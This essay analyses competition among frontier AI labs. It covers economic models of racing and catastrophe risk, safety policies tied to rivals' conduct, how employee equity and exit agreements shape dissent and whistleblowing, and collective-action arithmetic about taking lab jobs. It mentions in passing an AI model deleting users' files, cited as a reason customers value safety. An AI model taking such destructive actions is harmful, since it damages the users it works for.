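*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Dread of AGI could explain these remarks, but so could competition. Firms in a small market would prefer a slowdown that binds everyone because it lets them be safer without losing their place.

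### How far to trust the models

The models treat all firms as equals, but real labs are not. Adding a sixth firm as big as the other five is a much larger change than adding Thinking Machines. New labs also bring in money that OpenAI or Anthropic might never have received, so when staff leave to start a lab, total resources can grow even as they are split among more firms. Some safety work also helps a firm compete, since customers avoid an AI model that deletes their files.

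*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that each new lab brings its own chips instead of taking chips from existing labs. Its model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. During that period, labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable.

| Labs | Compute spent on capability | Length of this period | Chance of catastrophe |
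|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the advantage of arriving early until three labs would choose to spend 50%. The figures also assume that five labs pose no more total danger than two working at the same speed. If each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as rivals join, but the total risk still rises with each added lab, up to the fifth.

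Rivals may hold back from racing even without a government to restrain them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and see when the other does. They race when the shared danger is low, but when it is high enough, racing is no longer stable and they hold back until safety research catches up. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. Secrecy makes holding back harder, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a lead before its rival reacts. Even a small new lab would therefore be a problem if it showed nobody its work for two years.

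The models also differ on whether one cautious lab can slow the rest. UChicago Harris reports that if a firm convincingly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's main case, a small slowdown by one of three labs doesn't change the others' speed, and a large one slows them only partly.

### What the labs have put in writing

Labs' published safety policies are the closest they come to such a commitment. A typical policy lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the protections the lab will have in place before it trains or releases a model with those abilities. Since the start of 2025, the three leading labs have all added terms about their rivals to these policies.

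Google DeepMind said in the February 2025 version of its safety framework that its decision to adopt the listed protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself permission to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly.

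Anthropic made the largest change. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its protections could handle. In February 2026, it dropped the promise to pause on its own. The new policy still provides for a delay, but mainly if Anthropic leads the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, said at the time that unilateral commitments did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

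These clauses have a reasonable argument behind them. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make weapons, a second lab prevents little harm by withholding a similar one, and it loses customers and influence. But when several labs have the same clause, each may judge the others' safeguards to be weaker than its own, and then all of them can relax their safeguards without breaking a promise.

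People behave similarly in the laboratory. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants who chose in each round between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. Participants chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had done so and when they were behind. The researchers had expected the size of the risk and people's general attitude to risk to matter, but found support for neither. They examined the opponent's effect only afterwards. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment can't show how readily people endanger others to keep up.

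The labs have also become stricter in some ways. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under tougher protections than any of its earlier models, before establishing that the model needed them. That summer, OpenAI postponed a model with downloadable weights to run more safety tests, then released it in August. OpenAI's security restrictions on Astra in August 2026 also held back work on that model. These steps burdened the labs but didn't necessarily slow them much, since most of the computing power freed by the Astra restrictions went to other projects.

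The newest requirements come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. The signatories have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Outside auditors add an independent check to policies that labs used to interpret by themselves.

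But the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In Gan's model, if three racing labs must each raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, with no speed limit, they also raise capability research from 50% to 75%. They take the extra computing power from what they use to serve customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to 54%. Real labs need the customers' money, so they would probably speed up less.

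### Rivalry between firms or personal motives

The changes in the labs' policies look like responses to rival firms. The clauses that loosen the policies refer to other developers, and Kaplan gave competition as the reason for Anthropic's change. No lab has said that it weakened a policy to protect its employees' shares, though a lab that did so would be unlikely to say so publicly.

Comparing Google with OpenAI and Anthropic partly tests whether employees' wealth or rivalry between firms is the main cause. Google's AI researchers receive shares in a company that also earns money from advertising, so their wealth depends less on frontier AI than that of OpenAI's or Anthropic's staff. If employees' wealth were the main cause, Google DeepMind's policy should depend less on what rivals do. But Google DeepMind had a clause making its policy depend on rivals' actions before OpenAI did. This favours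 rivalry between firms as the explanation, though three labs are too few to prove anything.

The timing of Anthropic's change fits either explanation. It came in the same month as a $30 billion funding round and preparations for an employee share sale, when a promise to stop training would have worried investors. It also came when several labs were releasing stronger models every few months. An outsider can't separate the two explanations without knowing what Anthropic's leaders discussed.

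Personal motives may matter more in determining who the rivals are. If Murati, Sutskever and LeCun had stayed where they were, there would be three fewer labs, and if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, the race would be missing one of its leaders. Ambition for wealth can explain only part of this, because some founders left over disagreements about ideas or safety. It may also explain why investors were willing to fund them.

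Shares can also make people care more about which lab wins. An employee whose savings are all in one lab resembles a team with high enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, because a rival's success would leave the employee with little. A fund that holds shares in every lab resembles a team with low enmity. With five teams and μ at 1, halving enmity ($e$) from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%. So a lab might race less hard if its staff held shares in the whole industry and had some say in how fast the lab goes.

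Staff do have one way to influence speed, by threatening to leave. A lab that stopped training for six months could lose researchers who want to work on the strongest models or whose unvested shares had fallen in value, and Weng and Zoph show how quickly well-known researchers find another job. An executive might therefore decide against a pause for fear of losing staff, even if no rival were close behind. Exit interviews after a real pause could test this, but no leading lab has yet stopped training for long enough. Some employees fear the opposite, that executives will put profit ahead of caution whatever the staff want.

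## What company shares do to dissent inside the labs

An employee who thinks a lab is moving too fast can object at work, warn the public or resign. Each is a bigger financial risk for someone who still has shares to lose than for someone who has already sold them. The same pay package could therefore discourage dissent in an employee's first year and make it easier by the fifth.

### Why shareholders might keep quiet

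The most obvious reason employees don't dissent is that they fear losing unvested shares, whether they resign or the lab fires them for speaking out. The loss is worse for people who expect AGI soon. An engineer who expects to work for another thirty years can hope to earn back a lost million dollars, but one who expects AGI to end paid work in three years may see the shares as a last chance at wealth. Believing in the individual race therefore makes it harder to resign, even if the lab's pay stays the same.

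Employees may also want to protect the price of shares they already own. A single warning rarely moves the price of a company worth more than a trillion dollars, and the person who gives it bears only a small part of any loss, much less than their colleagues bear together. A warning that took 1% off Anthropic's IPO price would have cost its employees more than $2 billion in total. Some people who would accept their own part of that loss might still not want to inflict the rest on their friends.

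Shares might also affect what employees believe. Scheetz, Wall and Wilson's *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions* cites research by Bocian and Wojciszke, who found that people are much more tolerant of an immoral act when they benefit from it. Lab employees would struggle to believe that AI is harmless when their own chief executives warn about it. They can more easily believe that a dangerous technology is coming anyway and that their lab will handle it better than its rivals. That belief makes a very well-paid job look like a public service. It may also be correct, and an outsider can't tell whether an employee holds it for good reasons or because of the money. Legal protection for whistleblowers would not reduce this bias, because people who have it don't think they are hiding anything.

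Cash from selling shares makes dissent easier, because employees who have it can live without a salary and lose nothing on the shares they sold if the price falls. But even $10 million may never feel like enough to someone who thinks that wealth rankings will become permanent.

### What it costs to resign

Suppose that an engineer joins a lab and receives shares worth $2 million, which vest evenly over four years. The first instalment arrives after six months and the rest monthly. Soon after the engineer joins, the share price quadruples, roughly as Anthropic's valuation did between February and November 2026. The grant is now worth $8 million. Before tax, resigning would have these effects:

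| When the engineer resigns | Vested shares kept | Unvested shares lost |
|---|---|---|
| After 4 months | $0 | $8 million |
| After 6 months | $1 million | $7 million |
| After 2 years | $4 million | $4 million |
| After 4 years | $8 million | $0 |

The last column overstates the cost, because most of the unvested shares are pay for work the engineer hasn't done yet, and another lab would also pay for that work. If it offered a $2 million grant over four years, an engineer who moved after two years would lose $4 million of old shares and receive $1 million of new ones over the next two years, a net loss of $3 million. If the share price had never risen, the old shares would have been worth only $1 million, and the new grant would have fully replaced them. So unvested shares tie people to a lab mainly when the price has risen since they joined, as it has for many people at the leading labs.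 An engineer who leaves AI altogether, as someone worried about AGI might want to, gets no new grant to offset the loss.

If the engineer leaves after four months, they give up the first instalment of $1 million, which two more months of work would have secured. Someone who has decided to resign on principle would need an urgent reason not to wait.

After two years, the engineer owns $4 million of vested shares. If they can't sell these before speaking out, a 5% fall in the share price costs them $200,000. Selling first would avoid that loss. Anthropic's staff could sell only some of their shares at first after the IPO, so most of the wealth that is supposed to make people independent was still tied to the company's success.

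### Evidence from accounting fraud

No one has published data on how shares affect dissent at AI labs. The closest evidence comes from companies that misreported their finances. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, examined whether such companies give ordinary employees more stock options, and whether the options discourage whistleblowing. They collected shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2011, which gave them 784 cases of alleged misreporting at 663 companies. Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016) describes the control group as all the other companies in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay, that had no alleged violation. Posner (2016) gives the averages:

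| Companies | Options granted to ordinary employees, as a percentage of all shares |
|---|---|
| No alleged violation | 1.62% |
| Accused, before the violation | 2.17% |
| Accused, during the violation | 2.49% |
| Accused, after it became public | 1.67% |

Accused companies where no employee blew the whistle granted options worth 2.44% of their shares during the violation, compared with 1.37% at those where an employee went to a regulator or the press. (Both figures are below the overall average of 2.49%, so that average must come from a slightly different set of companies.) Employees' total option holdings differed by almost the same proportion, at 6.14% of shares in companies without a whistleblower and 3.47% in companies with one.

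Call and colleagues think managers grant options partly to buy employees' silence. Misreporting usually inflates the share price, so an employee with options profits as long as nobody finds out. Rajgopal said in a press release that even a small increase in share-based pay can make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing.

The data do not show that clearly. More than half of the gap between the accused companies and the control group existed before the violations began, when there was nothing to hide. Grants may have fallen afterwards because few people want options in a company that has just been through a scandal. The comparison between companies with and without a whistleblower is more striking, but those companies may differ in other ways. A fast-growing company might grant many options because it is short of cash, and have young, optimistic staff who don't suspect anything. The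 accounting scholar Richard Sloan made a similar objection in his discussion of the study in the same issue of the journal (Sloan, 2016). He calls the evidence intriguing but "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects", and asks for research that rules out other explanations. Call and colleagues concede that they could not observe why employees kept quiet or spoke up.

There is better evidence that money can persuade people to speak. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined how frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Someone who exposes fraud against the US government can collect 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. These rewards mostly matter in industries that sell a lot to the government, such as healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but 14% in industries where the rewards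 were not available. Three whistleblowers whose cases had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. If a large reward makes people more willing to speak, a large loss probably makes them less willing, though the study did not test that.

Whistleblowers have a lot to lose besides shares. Dyck and colleagues found 27 cases in which an employee exposed fraud. Ten hid their identity, and of the 17 whose names came out, 14 lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Congress strengthened legal protection against dismissal in 2002, but the share of cases exposed by employees fell from 18% to 13%. So even if a lab paid no equity, many employees would still have reasons to keep quiet.

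Scheetz and colleagues tested the effect of options directly by asking 211 people who had received them to imagine a manager who discovers that a superior is inflating profits. The manager earns about 80% of their yearly pay in options. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report the fraud through an anonymous hotline. Some read that a quarter of the options would vest the next day, others that it would take four years. The options were profitable to use at the current share price for some participants but not for others.

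People with profitable options that were about to vest were the most willing to report, averaging 6.04, though they should have been the least willing if fear of loss were decisive. A separate group without options in the story averaged 5.85, compared with 5.69 for everyone with options, but that difference could easily be chance. Scheetz and colleagues conclude that Sloan's doubts were justified.

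But the experiment can't settle the matter either. Participants risked nothing by pressing a number on a screen, and almost everyone says they would report fraud. More than half of the comparison group had also held options at some point in their careers. Participants with options about to vest were much more candid about selling their shares. When asked, 65% said they would sell on discovering the fraud, although most participants knew that this would be illegal insider trading. Some may have been so willing to report the fraud because they also planned to sell.

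Other experiments suggest that the details of pay matter. Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), in *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, compared managers who held restricted stock with managers who could sell freely. Restricted stock made whistleblowing more likely if there was a large reward for it, but could discourage it if there was none. Scheetz (2021), in *Restricted Stock is on the Rise*, found that longer vesting went with more whistleblowing in public companies and less in private ones. If that pattern held at frontier labs, Anthropic's IPO alone might have changed how unvested shares affect its employees' willingness to blow the whistle, though a single experiment on accounting fraud is weak support for that prediction.

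Most dissent at the labs also has little in common with reporting fraud. A whistleblower who exposes false accounts reveals a secret crime, and the share price falls when it comes out. A researcher who says that AI might kill everyone is describing a danger that the lab's own leaders discuss in public, and may not be accusing anyone of breaking a law. There is no reward for calling a lawful training run reckless, and some investors may take the warning as a sign that the technology is powerful and therefore valuable.

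The fraud research gives some support to the idea that shareholders sometimes want problems exposed. Scheetz and colleagues found in their experiment that people who scored higher on a questionnaire about self-interest were more willing to report fraud, and suggest that these people wanted to stop it before it ruined the company. A lab's employees have a similar reason to report a safety failure that could lead to lawsuits or a ban, but less financial reason to oppose something that makes the company richer while endangering everyone else.

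### OpenAI's staff letter of November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and said he had not been candid with it. By Monday, nearly all of the company's 700-plus employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought him back, according to Fortune (2023). Altman returned as chief executive late on Tuesday.

The employees had money at stake. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Three former employees who had planned to sell told Clark, Holmes and Victor, in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, that by Saturday they expected the sale to collapse or go ahead at a lower price. The sale was back on after Altman returned, and Heeter and Clark, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman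 Returns*, put its size at up to $1 billion or possibly more. If current employees had sold the full $1 billion, they would have received an average of about $1.4 million each, but former employees and other investors could sell too.

Employees also had good reasons to sign that had nothing to do with shares. In the letter, they complained that the board had given no evidence for its allegations and said the directors lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees", as PYMNTS reports. Many employees probably liked Altman, and it must have been awkward to be one of the few who hadn't signed. Signing was also fairly safe, because Microsoft had told the employees it would offer all of them jobs.

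Because almost everyone signed, the list of signatures can't separate these motives. Recent hires with nothing vested must have signed at nearly the same rate as people with a lot to sell, or the total could not have been so high. If the shares had been the main reason, the people with a lot to sell should have been more eager to sign. The recent hires may have cared about the future value of their unvested shares, or may not have been thinking about money.

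The board's public complaint was about Altman's honesty, not the speed of development, so the letter is also not a clear case of employees opposing restraint. But a board is one of the few bodies that can order a lab to slow down. After 2023, any director considering this knew that staff might threaten to leave, and that a pending share sale would give them a reason to.

### The exit agreements of 2024

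Until 2024, OpenAI kept a hold over employees through their shares even after the shares had vested, when it should have had none. That May, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or disclose that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars (Piper, quoted in Willison, 2024).

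In the example of the engineer who leaves after two years, this would have put at risk both the unvested shares and the $4 million in the middle column of the table. It also removed the main advantage of being rich, because employees could no longer speak safely after leaving. And it affected the people best placed to warn the public. *When Employees Speak Up* explains that in American lawsuits over misreporting, the confidential witnesses who describe what went on inside a company are mostly former employees.

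Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his apology, in which he wrote that he had not known about the provision but should have. Within a week of Piper's first report, OpenAI released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it and told them it would not cancel any vested shares, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

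The provision could have kept former employees quiet even if OpenAI never used it, and people who signed and stayed silent left no trace. Fortune reported that in 2025 a group of former employees, including Steven Adler and Daniel Kokotajlo, publicly opposed OpenAI's plan to escape the control of its nonprofit parent. This is weak evidence that ending the exit agreements made people more willing to speak, because the restructuring also gave them something new to object to, and Kokotajlo had already refused to sign when he left.

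The episode is the clearest evidence that a lab has used equity to discourage criticism, because the terms were written down and OpenAI admitted to them. But it concerns former employees. Even without such an agreement, current employees can see that they could lose their unvested shares if they criticize their lab publicly.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views within five days.

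Coxon left Anthropic after four months. He told Axios that employees must stay for six months before any shares vest, so he gave up his entire grant. If he had stayed two more months, the first instalment would have vested about a week and a half before the IPO. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said in Mills (2026), *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. The article contrasts him with researchers who had resigned over safety after years of work, and "presumably" after their shares had vested.

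This shows that unvested shares do not stop everyone. But Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, where he had spent most of the previous three years. Nobody has reported how many, but they could be worth a great deal because OpenAI's valuation has risen so much. If so, his resignation also supports the idea that wealth makes it easier to leave. He criticized OpenAI despite owning those shares. Under the exit agreements that OpenAI dropped in 2024, he might have lost all of them for his posts.

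Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about what would happen later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He did not accuse Anthropic of hiding anything. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon argued researchers can see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. His argument was about rivalry between companies, and he did not say that his colleagues' shares kept them quiet.

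Coxon's colleagues also spoke up. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people want) at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Other colleagues called Coxon's posts "broadly accurate", according to paddo, and Dario Amodei wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

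It was remarkable for employees and a chief executive to write these things in public two months before an IPO. If Anthropic's staff had been keeping quiet to protect the share price, Hubinger would have been one of the last people to say that the company had no plan. The posts also did no obvious damage to the price. About a month later, Anthropic and its banks were still discussing a valuation of nearly $2 trillion with investors. The valuation then fell, but by that time much else was happening in the markets.

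Hubinger and Amodei stayed in their jobs, however, and Amodei later published a plan for continuing to build. Anthropic's culture makes it acceptable to say that AI might kill everyone. It may be harder to say that Anthropic should therefore stop, which would cost colleagues far more money. Shares could affect what people think should be done about the danger without affecting how large they say it is. But Hubinger's stated view is a reason to stay even for someone with no shares. If AGI is coming and nobody knows how to make it safe, a person who might find out has a strong reason to keep working on it.

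### The anonymous warnings of November 2026

On November 24, five days after Anthropic's IPO, Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), a report based on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. These sources described unreleased models so powerful that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees who knew what a release could lead to feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several thought executives no longer grasped how serious the risks were.

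The companies disagree. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. It also argued that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. This is a fair objection to employees who would withhold models from the public but keep using them for research.

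Some Anthropic employees told a journalist that it might be necessary to stop releasing new models. Most of the staff's wealth was still tied to a share price that had existed for less than a week, and stopping would have hurt that price badly. Their comments are hard to reconcile with the idea that shares have silenced the staff.

But they did so anonymously. A named critic risks unvested shares, a job and the goodwill of colleagues, while an anonymous critic risks these only if the company identifies them. Equity may change the form of dissent more than its amount. Anonymous warnings are less useful to the public, because nobody can check how senior the source is, how much they saw or whether they have a grudge. *When Employees Speak Up* makes the same point about confidential witnesses in court, whose anonymity protects them from retaliation but makes their testimony less credible. Employees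 also had reasons to want anonymity before labs paid them in shares. More than a third of the employees in the study by Dyck and colleagues hid their names.

The Axios sources' shareholdings are unknown. They could be new hires with few vested shares, or early employees who are rich enough not to care about their shares. Some may not work at either company, since the report also draws on people outside them. Two dozen people are also a small part of a workforce of many thousands, so the report can't show how common their view is.

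### Who leaves and who stays

Even if shares never changed anyone's mind, they could change the balance of opinion in a lab by affecting who works there. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, 300 of whom are deeply worried about its pace. Each year, 20% of the worried employees resign, along with 5% of the others. After three years without hiring, about 154 worried employees and 600 others remain, so the worried employees have fallen from 30% of the staff to about 20%. A manager who asks around will find less opposition, even though nobody has become less worried.

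Hiring can have the same effect much faster. If the lab instead doubled in size within a year, and only one in ten new employees was deeply worried, the proportion would fall from 30% to 20% even if nobody left. Staff numbers at the frontier labs have been growing at least this fast, and Amodei has warned that more people are joining Anthropic for the money. So the individual race may weaken restraint more by bringing in new people than by affecting those already there.

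Unvested shares could also slow this change. Some worried employees who would otherwise resign stay for the money, and they can still object in meetings, refuse to work on certain projects or, like Hubinger, describe the situation publicly. If objections from inside improve safety more than resignations do, the shares do some good. But if these employees keep quiet until their next shares vest, the lab benefits from their work without anyone hearing their warnings. Coxon and Hubinger agree about the danger but made opposite choices, and no one can yet say which of them did more to reduce it.

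The employees who would give up the least money by leaving are often those who joined early, because most of their shares have vested. They may include many of the people who cared about safety before the lab was worth much. A lab could therefore lose its most cautious senior people just as new employees arrive with their shares still unvested. But early employees tend to have friends, status and influence at the lab, and many seem to stay long after they could afford to leave.

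Public resignations are a poor guide to how company shares affect dissent. Newspapers report on researchers who leave with a warning, but not on those who read the same documents and say nothing because their shares have yet to vest. Dyck and colleagues warn that their own data have this gap. People who speak up are presumably those who had the most reason to or the least to lose, so their experience understates what everyone else would lose. People who resign quietly also go unnoticed, whether they left because of conscience, exhaustion or a better offer.

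The labs could learn more from records they already keep. If employees delay resigning to collect their shares, fewer should leave in the weeks before an instalment vests than just after. Anthropic could compare resignations in the fifth and seventh months of employment, and see whether the difference is larger among staff who work on safety. It could also compare people who joined shortly before a jump in the company's valuation with people who joined shortly after. The two groups would do similar work, but the earlier one would have much more to lose. If the earlier group raised fewer safety concerns internally, that would be far better evidence that shares discourage dissent than any single resignation.

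## Whether the sum of these choices is a collective action problem

One engineer who takes a lab job, or one employee who keeps quiet, barely changes the course of AI. But thousands of such choices could produce an outcome that everyone who made them dislikes, in which case they would all gain from an agreement to hold back. The race could also be good for the people in it and bad for everyone else, or good for nearly everyone. Simple arithmetic shows what separates these cases, using dollar amounts and probabilities that are illustrations, not estimates.

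### A game with 10,000 candidates

Suppose that $N$ candidates can each join a frontier lab or stay out. Joining is worth $b$ to the person who joins. It also costs every candidate, including that person, an amount $c$, for example because AGI arrives sooner or becomes more dangerous. Whatever the others do, joining leaves a candidate better off by $b - c$, so everyone joins if $b$ is greater than $c$. Each then ends up with $b - Nc$, which is a loss if $b$ is less than $Nc$. The candidates therefore all join, to their common loss, when

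$$c < b < Nc$$

Take 10,000 candidates, a gain of $5 million from joining, and a cost of $1,000 to every candidate for each person who joins. A single candidate faces these outcomes:

| What the other 9,999 do | This candidate joins | This candidate stays out |
|---|---|---|
| All stay out | Gains $4,999,000 | $0 |
| All join | Loses $5,000,000 | Loses $9,999,000 |

Joining is better by $4,999,000 in both rows. But when all 10,000 join for that reason, each ends up $5 million worse off than if none had joined.

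The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls this a Many-Person Dilemma and thinks such cases are extremely common. Parfit adds the condition that one person's choice must not lead many others to choose the same way, which is usually true in a group of 10,000 people but often not in a group of five.

A cost of $1,000 per joiner is high, since the 10,000 together cost each candidate $10 million. Loss of rank can't account for all of that $10 million. If the whole $5 million were a positional gain, as in competitive saving, the gains would cancel out and leave each candidate no worse off. For the candidates to lose overall, the race must also use something up or put something at risk.

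Competition for jobs at AI labs may use up the candidates' own time and money. Suppose that the labs have 1,000 jobs, each worth $5 million more than the alternative, and that a serious attempt to get one takes $100,000 of coaching and unpaid study. People will keep entering as long as their chance of a job is worth more than $100,000. If all have the same chance, they stop at 50,000 entrants, when each has a 2% chance of $5 million. Together they will have spent $5 billion to win jobs worth $5 billion. Economists call this rent dissipation, and it is one reason they worry when talented people crowd into contests for rank. Each entrant considers their own chance of winning but not the small reduction in everyone else's.

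This waste would not by itself speed up AI development, because the labs still hire 1,000 people. But a hospital or university that loses a good engineer to a year of interview practice gets nothing in return.

### When someone else takes the job

The game so far assumes that a job stays empty when a candidate turns it down. Let $r$ be replaceability, here the chance that someone from outside the 10,000 takes the job and does the same work. A refusal then spares each candidate only $(1-r)c$. If all 10,000 refuse, $rN$ replacements join instead, and each of the original candidates loses $rNc$ without having any shares to make up for it. Refusing together beats joining together only if

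$$b < (1-r)Nc$$

If $r$ is 0.9, refusing leaves each candidate $9 million worse off, whereas joining leaves them $5 million worse off. The last column of this table gives the number of people who would have to refuse together just to break even, if everyone else joined:

| Replaceability | Each one's loss if all 10,000 refuse | Each one's loss if all join | Refusals needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
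| 0 | $0 | $5 million | 5,000 |
| 0.25 | $2.5 million | $5 million | 6,667 |
| 0.5 | $5 million | $5 million | 10,000 |
| 0.9 | $9 million | $5 million | 50,000 |

With $r$ above 0.5, an agreement can help the 10,000 only if it includes the people who would replace them. Suppose that 100,000 people could do the work, the labs have 10,000 places, and each joiner costs each of the 100,000 people $1,000. If nobody refuses, each of the 10,000 who get places ends up $5 million worse off, and each of the other 90,000 ends up $10 million worse off. If everyone refuses, nobody loses anything. So the replacements would gain more from an agreement than the people they would replace. They are also harder to find, and many don't yet know that a lab might want them.

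The value of $r$ depends on how labs hire. It is close to 1 if a lab has a fixed number of positions, because the lab offers an unfilled one to the next candidate, and close to 0 if the lab hires everybody above a certain standard, because a refusal doesn't lead it to hire anyone else. Most labs are probably somewhere in between. If some candidates refuse, a lab may raise pay to attract a few others, but it may also decide to hire fewer people because each one is more expensive. When the supply of researchers and the labs' demand for them respond equally strongly to pay, the standard model of a labour market gives an $r$ of 0.5.

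80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a career advice nonprofit, argues that replaceability is a weak excuse. Labs choose the applicant they expect to do the job best, so the next person would probably do it less well. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that labs are short of talent, in which case an extra researcher adds to the work done. If 90% of people who refuse a job are replaced, and each replacement gets 80% as much done, the effective $r$ is 0.72. This is well below 0.9 but still too high for an agreement among these 10,000 to be worthwhile.

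For people who buy shares, $r$ is probably higher than for researchers, because other investors are usually ready to buy the same shares.

### Why large groups rarely hold back

Even if no one replaced the candidates who refused, each would give up $5 million to save the group $10 million in total, and would get back only $1,000 of that saving. More than 5,000 of the 10,000 candidates would therefore have to refuse before those refusing came out ahead, and each of them would do better still by joining while the rest refused.

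In 1965, the economist Mancur Olson argued that rational, self-interested people will not act for their common interest unless the group is quite small or there is "coercion or some other special device" to make them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who quotes this passage, writes that the argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

In a small group, people can see what the others do and respond. Suppose that three lab chiefs each gain $5 million by going fast, and that each fast lab costs every chief $3 million. If all go fast, each loses $4 million. A chief who slows down alone loses $6 million, but if the other two follow, nobody loses anything. Slowing down first is therefore better on average than going fast if the chance that both follow is more than one in three. A researcher among 10,000 can't hope to slow the others this way, because thousands of strangers would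 have to follow.

Under Olson's theory, restraint is more likely among the few people who run the labs than among the many who work there. The theory also suggests that a small research team whose members know one another and are hard to replace could bargain with the lab more easily than the whole staff could.

Parfit divides the solutions for large groups into political and moral ones. A political solution makes the harmful choice impossible or unprofitable. In the 10,000-person game, a tax on lab pay would have to take more than $4,999,000 of the $5 million to keep self-interested candidates away, so a direct limit on what the labs may do looks more practical. Getting such a law passed takes work, and each person would prefer to leave that work to others. Parfit thinks this second problem may be small in a well-organised democracy, where voting takes little effort once people understand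 the original dilemma.

The moral solutions depend on motives that many people already have. Trustworthy people can each promise to hold back if the others do. Some people dislike free riding on others' sacrifices, some ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do, and some care enough about the rest of the group to hold back. With no replacements, a candidate who values other people's money slightly more than half as much as their own would refuse the job, because refusing costs them $5 million and gives the others $10 million. But if $r$ is 0.9, refusing gives the others only $1 million. Even a perfect altruist would then take the job if it affected only the candidates.

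### "Someone else will do it"

People who take lab jobs despite their worries often say that their own contribution is too small to matter, or that someone else would do the work anyway. Parfit's reasoning weakens the first argument much more than the second.

An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours argued that one more researcher would add only 1/6,000 to the field, since about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021. But a tiny part of a huge harm can still be large. If 6,000 researchers together add six percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, each researcher's share is a one in 100,000 chance. In a world of 8 billion people, that amounts to 80,000 expected deaths.

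Parfit makes the same point about nuclear engineers. They might reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but not the same chance of killing a million people. They also could not ignore a one-in-a-million chance of a part failing disastrously on any given day if many reactors each had many such parts, because there would soon be a disaster.

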